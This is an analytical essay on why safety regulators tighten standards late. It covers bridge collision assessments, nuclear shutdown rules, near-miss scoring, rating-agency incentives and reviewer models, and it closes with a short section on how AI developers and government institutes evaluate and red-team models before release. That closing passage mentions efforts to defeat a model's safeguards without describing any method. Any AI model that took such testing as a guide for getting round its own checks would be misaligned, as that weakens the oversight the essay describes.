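In March 2025 the NTSB listed 68 bridges in 19 states whose owners had not assessed the collision risk from recent ship traffic. It started with 176 bridges over waterways used by ocean-going ships, plus others owned by the Army Corps of Engineers. It kept those that predated 1996, had piers in the water, and had enough height and ship traffic for large ships to pose a measurable risk. It then removed four of the remaining 72 because their owners had already done assessments and were planning improvements.

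One of those owners acted well before the Baltimore collapse. After earlier accidents at the Delaware Memorial Bridge, it studied the problem in 2019, which led to a plan for eight dolphins, each 80 feet across, costing $90 million to $100 million.

The NTSB asked the 30 owners of the other 68 bridges to calculate the risk and, if it was over the limit, to reduce it. The NTSB's summary of the owners' replies gives the results as of 25 November 2025:

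| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Over the limit | 14 |
| Under the limit | 22 |
| Still calculating | 32 |

The NTSB did not check the owners' calculations. The bridges over the limit include both spans of Maryland's Chesapeake Bay Bridge, five bridges in Louisiana, and the Benjamin Franklin and Walt Whitman bridges near Philadelphia. In July 2026 the owner of Michigan's Mackinac Bridge also reported a result under the limit, according to The Mining Journal's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* (2026).

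Age turned out to be a poor guide to danger. The Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, is under the limit. MTA Bridges and Tunnels (2025) put the frequency for New York's Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge at 0.00000477, about 600 times lower than the Key Bridge's. The agency sent the NTSB this figure within about two weeks of the request, so the calculation need not take long when the owner has the data. Badie suggested that some states may lack the expertise to do it.

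Physical protection is taking longer. Maryland plans to start building $170 million of protection for the Chesapeake Bay Bridge in spring 2027, according to Politico. The state says only a replacement would bring the bridge under the limit. That would cost more than $15 billion, and construction might not start until 2032. In February 2026 the Delaware River Port Authority had finished 60% of the design work for its two bridges and was still applying for grants. Its chief executive argued that better regulation of ships, rather than more concrete, was the long-term answer.

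None of these owners has a federal duty to upgrade. A House bill introduced in May 2025 would make assessments of pre-1996 bridges a condition of federal highway money, according to Congress Docket. But Politico found little interest in Congress, and the NTSB's chair declined to say whether assessments should be required.

The Coast Guard is already required to review critical waterways at least every five years, but 18 of its 41 port zones had no record of completing a review since 2015 (Schuler, 2026, *Coast Guard Key Bridge Inquiry Finds U.S. Ports Facing Growing Risks*). The programme responsible was short of nearly a third of its staff. The Tacony-Palmyra Bridge on the Delaware River was not among the 68 bridges. On 12 November 2026 a bulk carrier hit it, leaving its movable span temporarily unable to close (Schuler, 2026, *Singapore-Flagged Bulk Carrier Strikes Delaware River Bridge,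 Coast Guard Investigating*).

### Collapses and the rules that followed

NTSB's *Bridge Collapses and Other Infrastructure Failures* lists failures that led to new national standards:

| Failure | What followed |
|---|---|
| Silver Bridge, West Virginia, 1967 | National bridge inspection standards, 1970 |
| Sunshine Skyway Bridge, Florida, 1980 | Guide to collision risk, 1991 |
| Mianus River Bridge, Connecticut, 1983 | Special inspections of parts whose failure could bring down a bridge |
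| Schoharie Creek Bridge, New York, 1987, and Hatchie River Bridge, Tennessee | Underwater inspections |
| Tunnel ceiling, Boston, 2006 | Work on national tunnel inspection standards, 2008 |

The list is good evidence that visible failures often lead to stricter standards. It also helps explain the gap in Baltimore. Four of the five changes concerned inspection, which applies to existing structures. The other, a response to the Skyway collapse, was a design standard that officials could enforce only on new bridges. Inspections are poor at finding design faults. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed because its designers had made some connecting plates too weak, an error that routine visual inspections did not reveal.

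But the list can't show how often failures lead to new rules, because it includes only failures that did. In 2001 barges brought down part of the Queen Isabella Causeway in Texas, killing eight people, and in 2002 barges destroyed part of an interstate bridge in Oklahoma, killing 14. Both collapses came after the 1991 guide, and neither ended the exemption for existing bridges.

Like any list of disasters, this one leaves out early action, such as the protective dolphins that engineers installed at the Key Bridge in 1977, before any standard required them, and the 2019 studies of the Delaware Memorial Bridge. It also omits the warnings that came before each failure, so readers can't tell whether officials ignored an earlier analysis or had none to act on.

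## Nuclear reactor licensing and the use of near misses

*Book Review*, a discussion of Thomas Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, points out that the first reactor regulators had no history of accidents to learn from, whereas bridge engineers could study collapsed bridges. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated civilian reactors from 1954, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over in 1975, had to set many of their standards by calculation. The NRC later added a formal study of near misses.

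### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often to expect an accident.

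The assessment starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor. An event tree lists the safety systems that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure at each step. Multiplying the frequency of the disturbance by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that outcome.

Reactors had about ten such disturbances a year in the early 1980s (Minogue 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*). Each time, control rods should move into the core and quickly stop the chain reaction, which is called a scram. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 attempts, and the backup equipment then fails to prevent damage one time in ten.

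| Shutdown system | Backup equipment | Outcome | Frequency per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 10 × 0.9999 = 9.999 |
| Fails | Works | Core survives | 10 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 10 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The last row means one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation, or one a century among 100 reactors.

The hardest input to estimate is the chance of common-mode failure, in which several parts fail from a single cause. For example, two breakers worn out by the same poor maintenance could fail together almost as often as either fails alone.

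### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

Rasmussen's team published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. It identified small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, according to Wellock, in *Reactor Safety Study*.

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a small leak made worse by operator error. The plant lost some of its cooling water, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Water escaped through the valve, but a gauge showed the level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. According to the President's Commission that later investigated Three Mile Island, the operators apparently relied on the gauge and interfered with the emergency cooling pumps. They realised what had happened and closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, or 25 according to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS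 Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, both investigated. In February 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. But neither organisation told other plants how their operators should respond.

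On 28 March 1979 a reactor of the same make at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water while running near full power. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the accident began almost exactly as the earlier one had. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators again cut back the emergency cooling. This time the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the core melted, but very little radiation escaped.

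Before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had a general warning from the Reactor Safety Study for more than three years and a specific one from a near miss for 18 months. It tightened operator training, instruments and emergency planning only after the accident. The study had lost much of its authority by the time of the accident. A 1978 review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found that it greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC adopted a policy of caution about such numbers. The criticism was sound, but regulators could have warned operators about small leaks without knowing exactly how likely they were.

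### Reactors that fail to shut down

In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, warned that a common-mode failure could stop a reactor from shutting down when needed, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. In May the committee said an applicant should study ways to prevent such failures and limit their consequences, according to the group's *Fission Stories #106*.

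The official history in Minogue (1980), *Proposed Rulemaking to Amend 10 CFR Part 50*, shows that the argument then lasted for years. In August 1971 the committee and AEC staff agreed that the design of one proposed plant, Newbold Island, should be changed. Staff published a general position in September 1973, and manufacturers submitted analyses in 1974. In April 1978 NRC staff concluded that some corrective measures were necessary.

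Much of the dispute was about how often the shutdown system would fail. Estimates in the 1978 staff report ranged from 3 to 110 failures per million attempts, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*. In the event tree above, these failure rates would lead to 3 to 110 damaged cores per million years of operation. The staff later set a goal of no more than 10, so a reactor could pass or fail depending on whose estimate they used.

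Operating experience was too limited to settle the question. By 1980 commercial reactors had run for about 700 reactor-years. At ten disturbances a year, the shutdown system would have been needed about 7,000 times. Even if it had worked every time, its failure rate could have been as high as one in 2,300, at 95% confidence. A routine test had revealed the only common-mode failure of the main shutdown equipment. Researchers at the industry's Electric Power Research Institute argued in *Anticipated transients without scram* that the models were too pessimistic, because they predicted more failures than had occurred.

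After the Lewis review, NRC staff replaced their numerical goal with engineering judgement. The Three Mile Island accident then forced the agency to postpone all its work on the problem. In a July 1979 paper subtitled "Will It Ever End?", Stephen Hanauer, a senior NRC engineer, wrote that the risk was still acceptably small but could become unacceptable in future. His assessment makes the delay easier to defend, though the NRC was licensing more reactors in the meantime.

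In June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at a Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama failed to go fully into the core. In November 1981, the NRC published two possible rules and asked for comments on a third written by a group of utilities. Utilities sent 31 of the 39 comments, and the most common view was that no rule was needed.

### Salem and the 1984 rule

On 25 February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Both breakers that should have cut power to the control rods stayed closed. The reactor was at low power, and operators shut it down by hand after 30 seconds. At full power, a reactor of this type could have exceeded its pressure limit in about 100 seconds. Investigators then discovered that the same breakers had failed three days earlier.

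Poor maintenance had worn out the same part in both breakers. Epler had warned about this kind of failure, and the NRC had sent plants notices about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981, according to its *Issue 75*. On 8 July 1983, less than five months after Salem, the NRC required plants to improve their maintenance and testing of the breakers. Plants with Westinghouse reactors, such as Salem, or Babcock & Wilcox reactors also had to add a second automatic way to open the breakers.

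The broader rule followed on 26 June 1984, 15 years and four months after Epler's warning. It required backup equipment that worked independently of the main shutdown system. Installing the equipment then took more time.

Salem is the most likely trigger for the rule, which makes this tightening a response to a near miss. But the proposals came from earlier analysis, and in July 1982, seven months before Salem, the NRC had set up a task force to settle the matter. Minogue wrote in 1983 that the incidents "caused a concerted effort to expedite action". The NRC might have adopted the rule without them, but probably later.

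The final rule was also narrower than what the staff proposed in response to Salem. In 1983 the staff wanted Westinghouse reactors to have a second, independent shutdown system. The 1984 rule required one at pressurized-water reactors from two other manufacturers, but not at Westinghouse's, which could better withstand the rise in pressure.

In a 2003 review, the NRC judged the rule effective and cheaper than expected. No shutdown system had failed completely since 1984, and automatic shutdowns had fallen from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to 0.5 since 1997. That drop alone cut the risk by a factor of eight, but it came from a recommendation the NRC issued with the rule, not from the equipment the rule required. In 2003, estimates of the shutdown systems' failure rate still ranged from 1.8 to 57 per million attempts.

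### Scoring near misses

The Lewis review also recommended studying operating experience for signs of possible accidents. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

Analysts take the failures that occurred in an event as given, then use an event tree to calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. In the tree above, a failed shutdown would score 0.1, because the backup equipment has a one in ten chance of failing. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as significant if it scores at least one in a thousand.

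Few events score that high. Of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, 262 passed the lower threshold and 26 passed the higher one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. Hunter (2025) reported in the programme's *2024 Annual Report* that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and that analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24.

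The scores let the NRC compare events in different plants and years, and the agency has used them to check its goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. There is much less evidence that the scores changed requirements. The results go to the commissioners, a programme that tracks industry trends, and performance reports. Any of these could lead to a new rule, but reporting the results is not evidence that one followed.

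A later near miss at Davis-Besse illustrates the difficulty. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC responded in February 2003 by ordering stricter inspections of similar reactors, but the programme did not finish scoring the event until 2005.

### Tsunami estimates before Fukushima

In July 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, and put the chance at about 20% over 30 years. In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that such an earthquake could send waves of up to 15.7 metres onto its Fukushima Daiichi site. TEPCO had planned for 5.7 metres, and the ground around the four most exposed reactors was only about 10 metres above the sea.

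TEPCO's managers asked an engineering society to study the matter further instead of building defences. The company gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

The panel had little confidence in the probability it gave, and seismologists disagreed about the warning. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable, because the earthquake was much larger than predicted and a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have stopped the water. Watertight rooms for the electrical equipment might still have limited the damage.

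The operator of the Tokai plant, further south, did act on a new local tsunami estimate, raising the wall around its cooling pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. One of the three pumps flooded because workers had not finished sealing the wall, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled safely. Japan did not make stricter tsunami standards compulsory for existing reactors until July 2013, 11 years after the panel's warning.

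### The cost of strictness

Critics of American regulation argue that the NRC makes reactors too expensive in order to prevent unlikely accidents. Reactor construction costs rose several-fold in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because new requirements forced builders to redo work. If a utility burned coal instead, the pollution killed people, so strict review could itself cause deaths. But high interest rates and poor project management also raised costs, so regulation doesn't explain the whole increase.

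The shutdown rule shows why the two sides find it hard to agree. The NRC expected it to cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million in total. Suppose it cost $4.5 million per plant and removed the whole risk for 30 years. At the event tree's rate of 100 damaged cores per million reactor-years, it would prevent 0.003 accidents per plant and pay for itself if an accident cost more than $1.5 billion. At the lowest estimate of the failure rate, an accident would have to cost $50 billion. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, not counting the lost reactor, and Fukushima has cost far more than $50 billion.

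### Licensing reform in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Its main licensing proposal, published in July 2026, is more than 550 pages long. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates savings of $1.86 billion for the agency and industry. The proposal would set "data-backed thresholds" for deciding which accidents safety assessments must cover, and let plants use risk calculations to justify some changes. It would also extend licence renewals from 20 to 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

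Regulators now have much more operating experience than in 1978, which makes some numerical thresholds more reasonable. But the range of estimates still remaining in 2003 shows how uncertain the probability of a very rare failure can be. If the estimate is too low, a threshold could exclude a real danger.

The NRC also proposes to drop the rule that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while retaining its dose limits. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, a nuclear consultant said the rule made regulation a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases.

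By early September the agency had proposed nearly all the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. In October it finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, as Newsroom America reported in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that their own designs meet NRC requirements.

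In November the NRC announced that it would focus the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards on novel designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee can still take up an emerging problem like the one Epler raised in 1969, but it may have fewer chances to find one while reviewing a familiar design. The main licensing rule will take longer; in July the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

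## Why reviewers tend to wait

In most of the cases so far, someone had documented the danger years before the standard changed. The table shows each lag, counted from the first dated warning to the date the stricter standard took effect.

| Tightening | First warning | Trigger | Lag | Covered existing products? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings, from 1986 | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Until at least 2009, if it was real |
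| Corporate bond ratings after Enron | None dated | Visible failure | Unknown | Yes | Until at least 2007 |
| S&P's mortgage model, 2006 | Early 2004 | Failed test (late payments) | 2.5 years | No | Mass downgrades overtook it |
| Power to challenge insurers' private ratings, 2026 | 2022 | Analysis | About 4 years | Yes, one at a time | Too early to tell |
| Drug safety review, 1938 | 1933, for the wider bill | Deaths from an unreviewed drug | 5 years | No | Yes |
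| Drug trials and effectiveness, 1962 | About 1952, for trials | Failure elsewhere | About 10 years | Yes | Mostly, but one trial is now often enough |
| Powers over drugs on sale, 2008 | November 2000 | Visible failure | Over 7 years | Yes | Yes |
| Heart trials for diabetes drugs, 2008 | 2006 | Analysis | Over 2 years | No | FDA proposed ending the limits in 2020 |
| Grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | 2012 at Boeing, December 2018 at the FAA | Visible failure | 6 years, or 3 months | Yes | Until the redesign |
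| Hidden failures in aircraft, 2024 | May 2010 at the latest | Mixed | At least 14 years | No | Too early to tell |
| Ship collisions with bridges, 1994 | 1979 | Visible failure | About 15 years | No | Yes |
| Reactor operator training after Three Mile Island | 1975 | Visible failure | Over 3 years | Yes | Yes |
| Reactor shutdown systems, 1984 | February 1969 | Near miss | 15 years | Yes | Yes |
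| Japanese tsunami standards, 2013 | July 2002 | Visible failure | 11 years | Yes | Yes |

Six of the fourteen changes followed a visible failure, and analysis alone prompted two. These proportions don't measure how often reviewers act early, since most of the cases are well known only because something went wrong. But the dates show that ignorance can't explain most of the delays. Five other explanations fit the cases better, and several can apply to the same case.

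### Learning from quiet years

A reviewer may tighten after failures simply because failures are the evidence it learns from. Suppose a reviewer of a new technology starts out believing that the yearly failure rate averages 1/10. It gives this belief as much weight as ten years of experience with one failure. After t years with k failures, its estimate of the yearly failure rate is

(1 + k) ÷ (10 + t)

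Strict review is expensive, so the reviewer is strict only while the estimate is above 0.05. If the first failure comes in year 21, its record looks like this:

| Year | Failures so far | Estimated yearly rate | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.100 | Strict |
| 10 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.050 | Relaxed |
| 20 | 0 | 1/30 = 0.033 | Relaxed |
| 21 | 1 | 2/31 = 0.065 | Strict |
| 30 | 1 | 2/40 = 0.050 | Relaxed |

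This reviewer is sensible and has no conflict of interest, yet after its initial caution it tightens its standards only when something fails, and it relaxes them again after nine years without a failure. Carpenter and Ting use the same kind of updating in their model of drug approval, but there the updates are based on trial results rather than on whether a year passes without a failure.

The reviewer can easily relax too soon. If the true failure rate were 6% a year, the reviewer should stay strict forever, but it would still have a 54% chance of seeing ten quiet years in a row. Its strictness may also have caused the quiet years, which would make them weak evidence of what will happen once it relaxes. The threshold should also depend on how bad a failure would be. With a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the same reviewer would stay strict for 190 quiet years.

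If reviewers learn this way, standards should slip during long periods without failures and recover after failures. NASA (2013) describes such "pendulum swings" in its own history. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the crewed programme focused on safety again for several years, while cost-cutters turned to robotic spacecraft.

An earlier NASA disaster shows that a record without accidents can be weak evidence of safety. Many people at the agency believed that pure oxygen was safe in the Apollo cabin because the Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used it without a fire, according to space historian Andrew Chaikin. In 1967 a fire in an Apollo cabin killed three astronauts. Mercury and Gemini had made 16 crewed flights between them, and 16 flights without a fire are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fire risk as high as 17% per flight.

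Learning can't explain why S&P postponed its new mortgage model after the 2004 analysis. A reviewer who cared only about getting the estimate right would have changed the model then, before the failures.

### Visible and hidden mistakes

Reviewers also care about blame. Henry Miller, who spent about 15 years at the FDA, writes in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that approving a harmful product can end an official's career, while delaying a good one usually attracts little attention. Miller criticizes the agency's caution, but scholars with different views of the FDA also start from this asymmetry.

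In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) model reviewers as giving extra weight to the deaths a drug causes. Suppose that, for every 100 patients, a drug would save 14 and kill 10 others. It would save four lives on balance, but a reviewer who counts each death from the drug as 1.5 deaths gets 14 − 15 = −1 and rejects it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would give the deaths a drug causes the same weight as the deaths it prevents.

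Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, explains why such a reviewer would also take its time. In the model, a regulator watches trial results come in and keeps updating its estimate of how much harm a drug would do each year. It can approve the drug at any time, but it can't undo the damage to its reputation if the drug proves dangerous. Even a recall doesn't help, because the public takes it as proof that the approval was a mistake. The regulator therefore approves only when

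estimated yearly harm < (discount rate × benefit of approval) − value of waiting

The regulator's benefit from approving a drug is political, such as the gratitude of patients. Suppose approval is worth 100 units to the regulator, and its discount rate is 5% a year. If it knew a drug's effects exactly, it would approve any that did less than 5 units of damage a year to its reputation. Early in the review, when another trial could still change its mind, waiting might be worth 2 units, which would lower the limit to 3. A drug with estimated damage of 4 would then have to wait. It would pass later if the estimate stayed at 4 while the uncertainty shrank enough to raise the limit above 4.

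This model predicts strictness before anything has gone wrong, so it describes Frances Kelsey's thalidomide review well. In the model, reviewers can become less strict when patients with no other treatment organise, as AIDS patients did, because this raises the benefit of approval and therefore the limit. A legal deadline can also weaken strictness by making waiting less attractive. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter traces flaws in American drug review to the 1992 law that introduced such deadlines, rather than to greedy companies or inept officials.

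Familiarity has a similar effect. A regulator knows more about a company that has submitted many products, so it learns less by waiting. In Carpenter's model, such a company can get faster approval than an unknown one even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average. The model is about drugs, but the FAA was in a similar position with the 737, which it had known since the 1960s.

Caution also has limits when applicants know more than the reviewer. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company can run more experiments, submit its product or give up. The regulator can deter companies from submitting the worst products, but it can't reliably screen out products just below its standard, because companies with mediocre products keep experimenting, hoping for a better record.

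The same fear of blame that makes a reviewer slow to approve a product can later make it slow to withdraw the approval. Carpenter's model stops at approval, but its assumption about recalls suggests that withdrawal is certain to damage the reviewer's reputation, whereas if the reviewer waits, the product may cause no further visible harm. This would help explain why S&P didn't retest its old mortgage securities and why a new Vioxx label took 17 months. It also matters whether the public can trace the harm to the reviewer. Doctors could not tell which heart attacks Vioxx had caused, and Maryland could blame the owners of the *Dali*.

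Fear of blame does not easily explain why the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying between its two crashes. The first crash had already drawn attention to the agency's approval of the aircraft, and a second was bound to bring far more blame than a temporary grounding would. Officials who feared blame should have grounded the aircraft unless they thought a second crash very unlikely or expected the public to keep blaming the pilots.

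### Fees, booms and competition

A rating agency has a more direct reason to be lenient, since the borrower pays it. It also has a reason to be careful, because investors will stop trusting its ratings if too many highly rated securities default. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, model how the balance between these incentives changes over time.

In one model, a rating agency decides how much to spend on good analysts. Weaker analysts sometimes mistake a bad investment for a good one. The agency collects a fee for each good rating, but if an investment it rated well defaults, investors abandon the agency permanently.

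Suppose a rating agency expects future fees worth $100 million, which it would lose if a bad security it had graded as good defaulted. It can save $2 million this year by hiring cheaper analysts, but this adds a 10% chance that a bad security gets a good grade. In a recession, 40% of bad securities default within the year, so the expected loss from hiring cheaper analysts is 0.1 × 0.4 × $100 million = $4 million, and the agency keeps its good analysts. In a boom, only 10% default, so the expected loss is $1 million and the agency hires the cheaper analysts.

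Good analysts are also harder to keep in a boom, because banks offer them more. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro note that Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006. In October 2006 an S&P employee wrote that the company's "severe understaffing situation" had not visibly hurt its revenues. In their model, the effect is weaker when everyone expects the boom to continue, since the agency then has more future fees to lose.

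In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro also model the borrower's choice of agency. They find that agencies inflate ratings more when many investors take ratings at face value or when the expected damage from being caught is small. Both conditions are more likely in a boom. Rating shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. If two agencies each overrate a security one time in five, independently, a borrower that sees both ratings and publishes the better one will publish an inflated rating 36% of the time.

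These models predict loose standards in good times and stricter ones after a crash, when defaults are common and investors are suspicious. They don't imply that the stricter ratings will be better. Dimitrov and colleagues explain why they might not be, using a 2001 model by the economist Stephen Morris. In Morris's example, a social scientist who privately doubts that affirmative action is the right policy recommends it anyway, to avoid seeming racist. The policymaker therefore learns nothing from the recommendation. A rating agency accused of favouring its clients can protect itself in the same way, by giving low grades whatever its analysts believe.

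Suppose 10 out of 100 bonds will default. Before a scandal, an agency gives low grades to those 10 and to 10 sound ones, so a bond with a low grade has a 50% chance of default. After the scandal, the agency gives low grades to 20 more sound bonds. It still catches every default, but a bond with a low grade now has only a 25% chance of default, so investors have less reason to react to the grade.

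The models differ on how penalties affect reviewers. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, an agency with more to lose hires better analysts, while in Morris's, an adviser with more to lose hides what they know. Credit ratings provide an example of each, since they became more accurate after Enron but apparently less accurate after the Dodd-Frank Act. The decline may have occurred because Dodd-Frank increased the penalties for generous ratings but did not punish harsh ones, which made a low grade the safe choice even when it was wrong.

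Corporate ratings from 2002 to 2007 don't fit the business-cycle models well. The economy was growing and agencies were earning record fees, yet they seem to have graded companies more strictly than before. Agencies may have been more tempted to be lenient with mortgage securities, because these brought in the fastest-growing fees and were harder for investors to check. Fees also can't explain why the owner of the Key Bridge never calculated the bridge's risk. No applicant was paying the owner for a good result, and the owner had no competitors to lose business to.

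### Near misses read as successes

A near miss could teach a reviewer almost as much as a disaster, if the reviewer recognised it as a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate the manager of a space project whose mission, depending on the version of the story, succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed were clearly different. This pattern appeared among students and among NASA employees and contractors.

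In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that those who knew felt safer without necessarily thinking failure was less likely.

In the learning example, the reviewer's response to a near miss depends on how it counts the event. Suppose a near miss occurs in year 15, after no failures. If the reviewer records another quiet year, its estimate falls to 1/25, or 0.04, and it keeps its standards relaxed. If the event had an even chance of becoming a disaster, the reviewer could count it as half a failure. Its estimate would then be 1.5/25, or 0.06, and it would tighten its standards even though nobody was hurt. After a single near miss, though, it would relax them again in year 20.

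People can also learn the right lesson from a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The pattern held for Caribbean cruises, deep-water oil drilling and household evacuations before hurricanes, and across levels of expertise.

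Airlines seem to need a previous accident to see a near miss as a warning. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, a study of data from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines learned from near misses of a kind already known to cause accidents, but learned much less from other kinds. In March 2000, for example, a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The approach had worked before, but this time the jet broke through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

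Even a careful count of near misses can be ambiguous. In one month, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta's airport and five times at Memphis's. Memphis had far less traffic, so its rate was more than three times as high. The higher rate might mean that Memphis was more dangerous, or that its controllers were good at handling aircraft close together.

### Disasters as openings for old proposals

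Lawmakers have limited attention too. The political scientist John Kingdon called the moments when a proposal can pass "policy windows". In his account, specialists develop solutions for years with little notice, and one of these advances when a pressing problem coincides with favourable politics. A disaster can supply the problem and make opposition embarrassing, but it leaves little time to design a remedy, so lawmakers tend to pass solutions that specialists have already developed.

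If this is right, the new rules should resemble the old proposals even where those proposals don't address the disaster. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both fit, especially the 1962 rule on effectiveness, which had little to do with thalidomide. The account also helps explain why long delays often end suddenly, as when the NRC acted on its shutdown proposals 16 months after the Salem failure.

But the exemption for existing bridges survived the barge collisions in Texas and Oklahoma, although a remedy, assessing the old bridges, was already available. A disaster makes reform possible only if someone is ready to push for it, and probably no one with the power to make the assessments compulsory did. States would also have had to pay for any repairs.

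### When reviewers acted early

Reviewers who acted early usually already had the legal power to do so and didn't have to wait for a vote in Congress. Kelsey had that power under the 1938 act, the FAA can order repairs after a pattern of defect reports, and state insurance regulators write their own capital rules.

Requiring the applicant to prove safety also helped. Kelsey only needed to show that Merrell had not proved thalidomide safe, not that the drug was dangerous. Once a product is in use, the reviewer often has to prove that it is dangerous. FAA officials said they lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX, though nobody had data showing that pilots could reliably cope with MCAS.

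Early action was easier when the warning was a number that people could compare directly with a limit and the remedy was cheap. At the Tokai nuclear plant, acting on the new tsunami estimate meant adding 1.2 metres to a wall. TEPCO's estimate for Fukushima was just as specific, but it was ten metres higher than the company had planned for. The diabetes guidance is a partial exception, because the FDA imposed expensive trials based on a disputed signal. However, the companies paid for those trials, and the Vioxx case was still recent.

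Near misses are more useful when staff can report them safely. A review published by LSE of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes how aviation's rules make errors easier to report, so that experts can learn from incidents. Leaders matter too. According to Design World, *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* found that NASA recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. The paper used records of problems on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010.

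Someone still has to act on the reports. The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems three times before the Salem failure, but it required better maintenance only afterwards.

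## AI evaluation so far, and what has prompted it to tighten

In the United States and the European Union, a company can release an advanced AI model without any agency's approval. The main reviewer is the company itself, whereas under the issuer-pays system a borrower at least hires another firm to rate its debt.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Each company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a threshold. The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

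Outside bodies test some models too, mostly by agreement with the developers. They include the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's voluntary agreements let it examine models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, testers from government, private organisations and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

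### Who can block a release

| Reviewer | Source of its authority | Power over a release |
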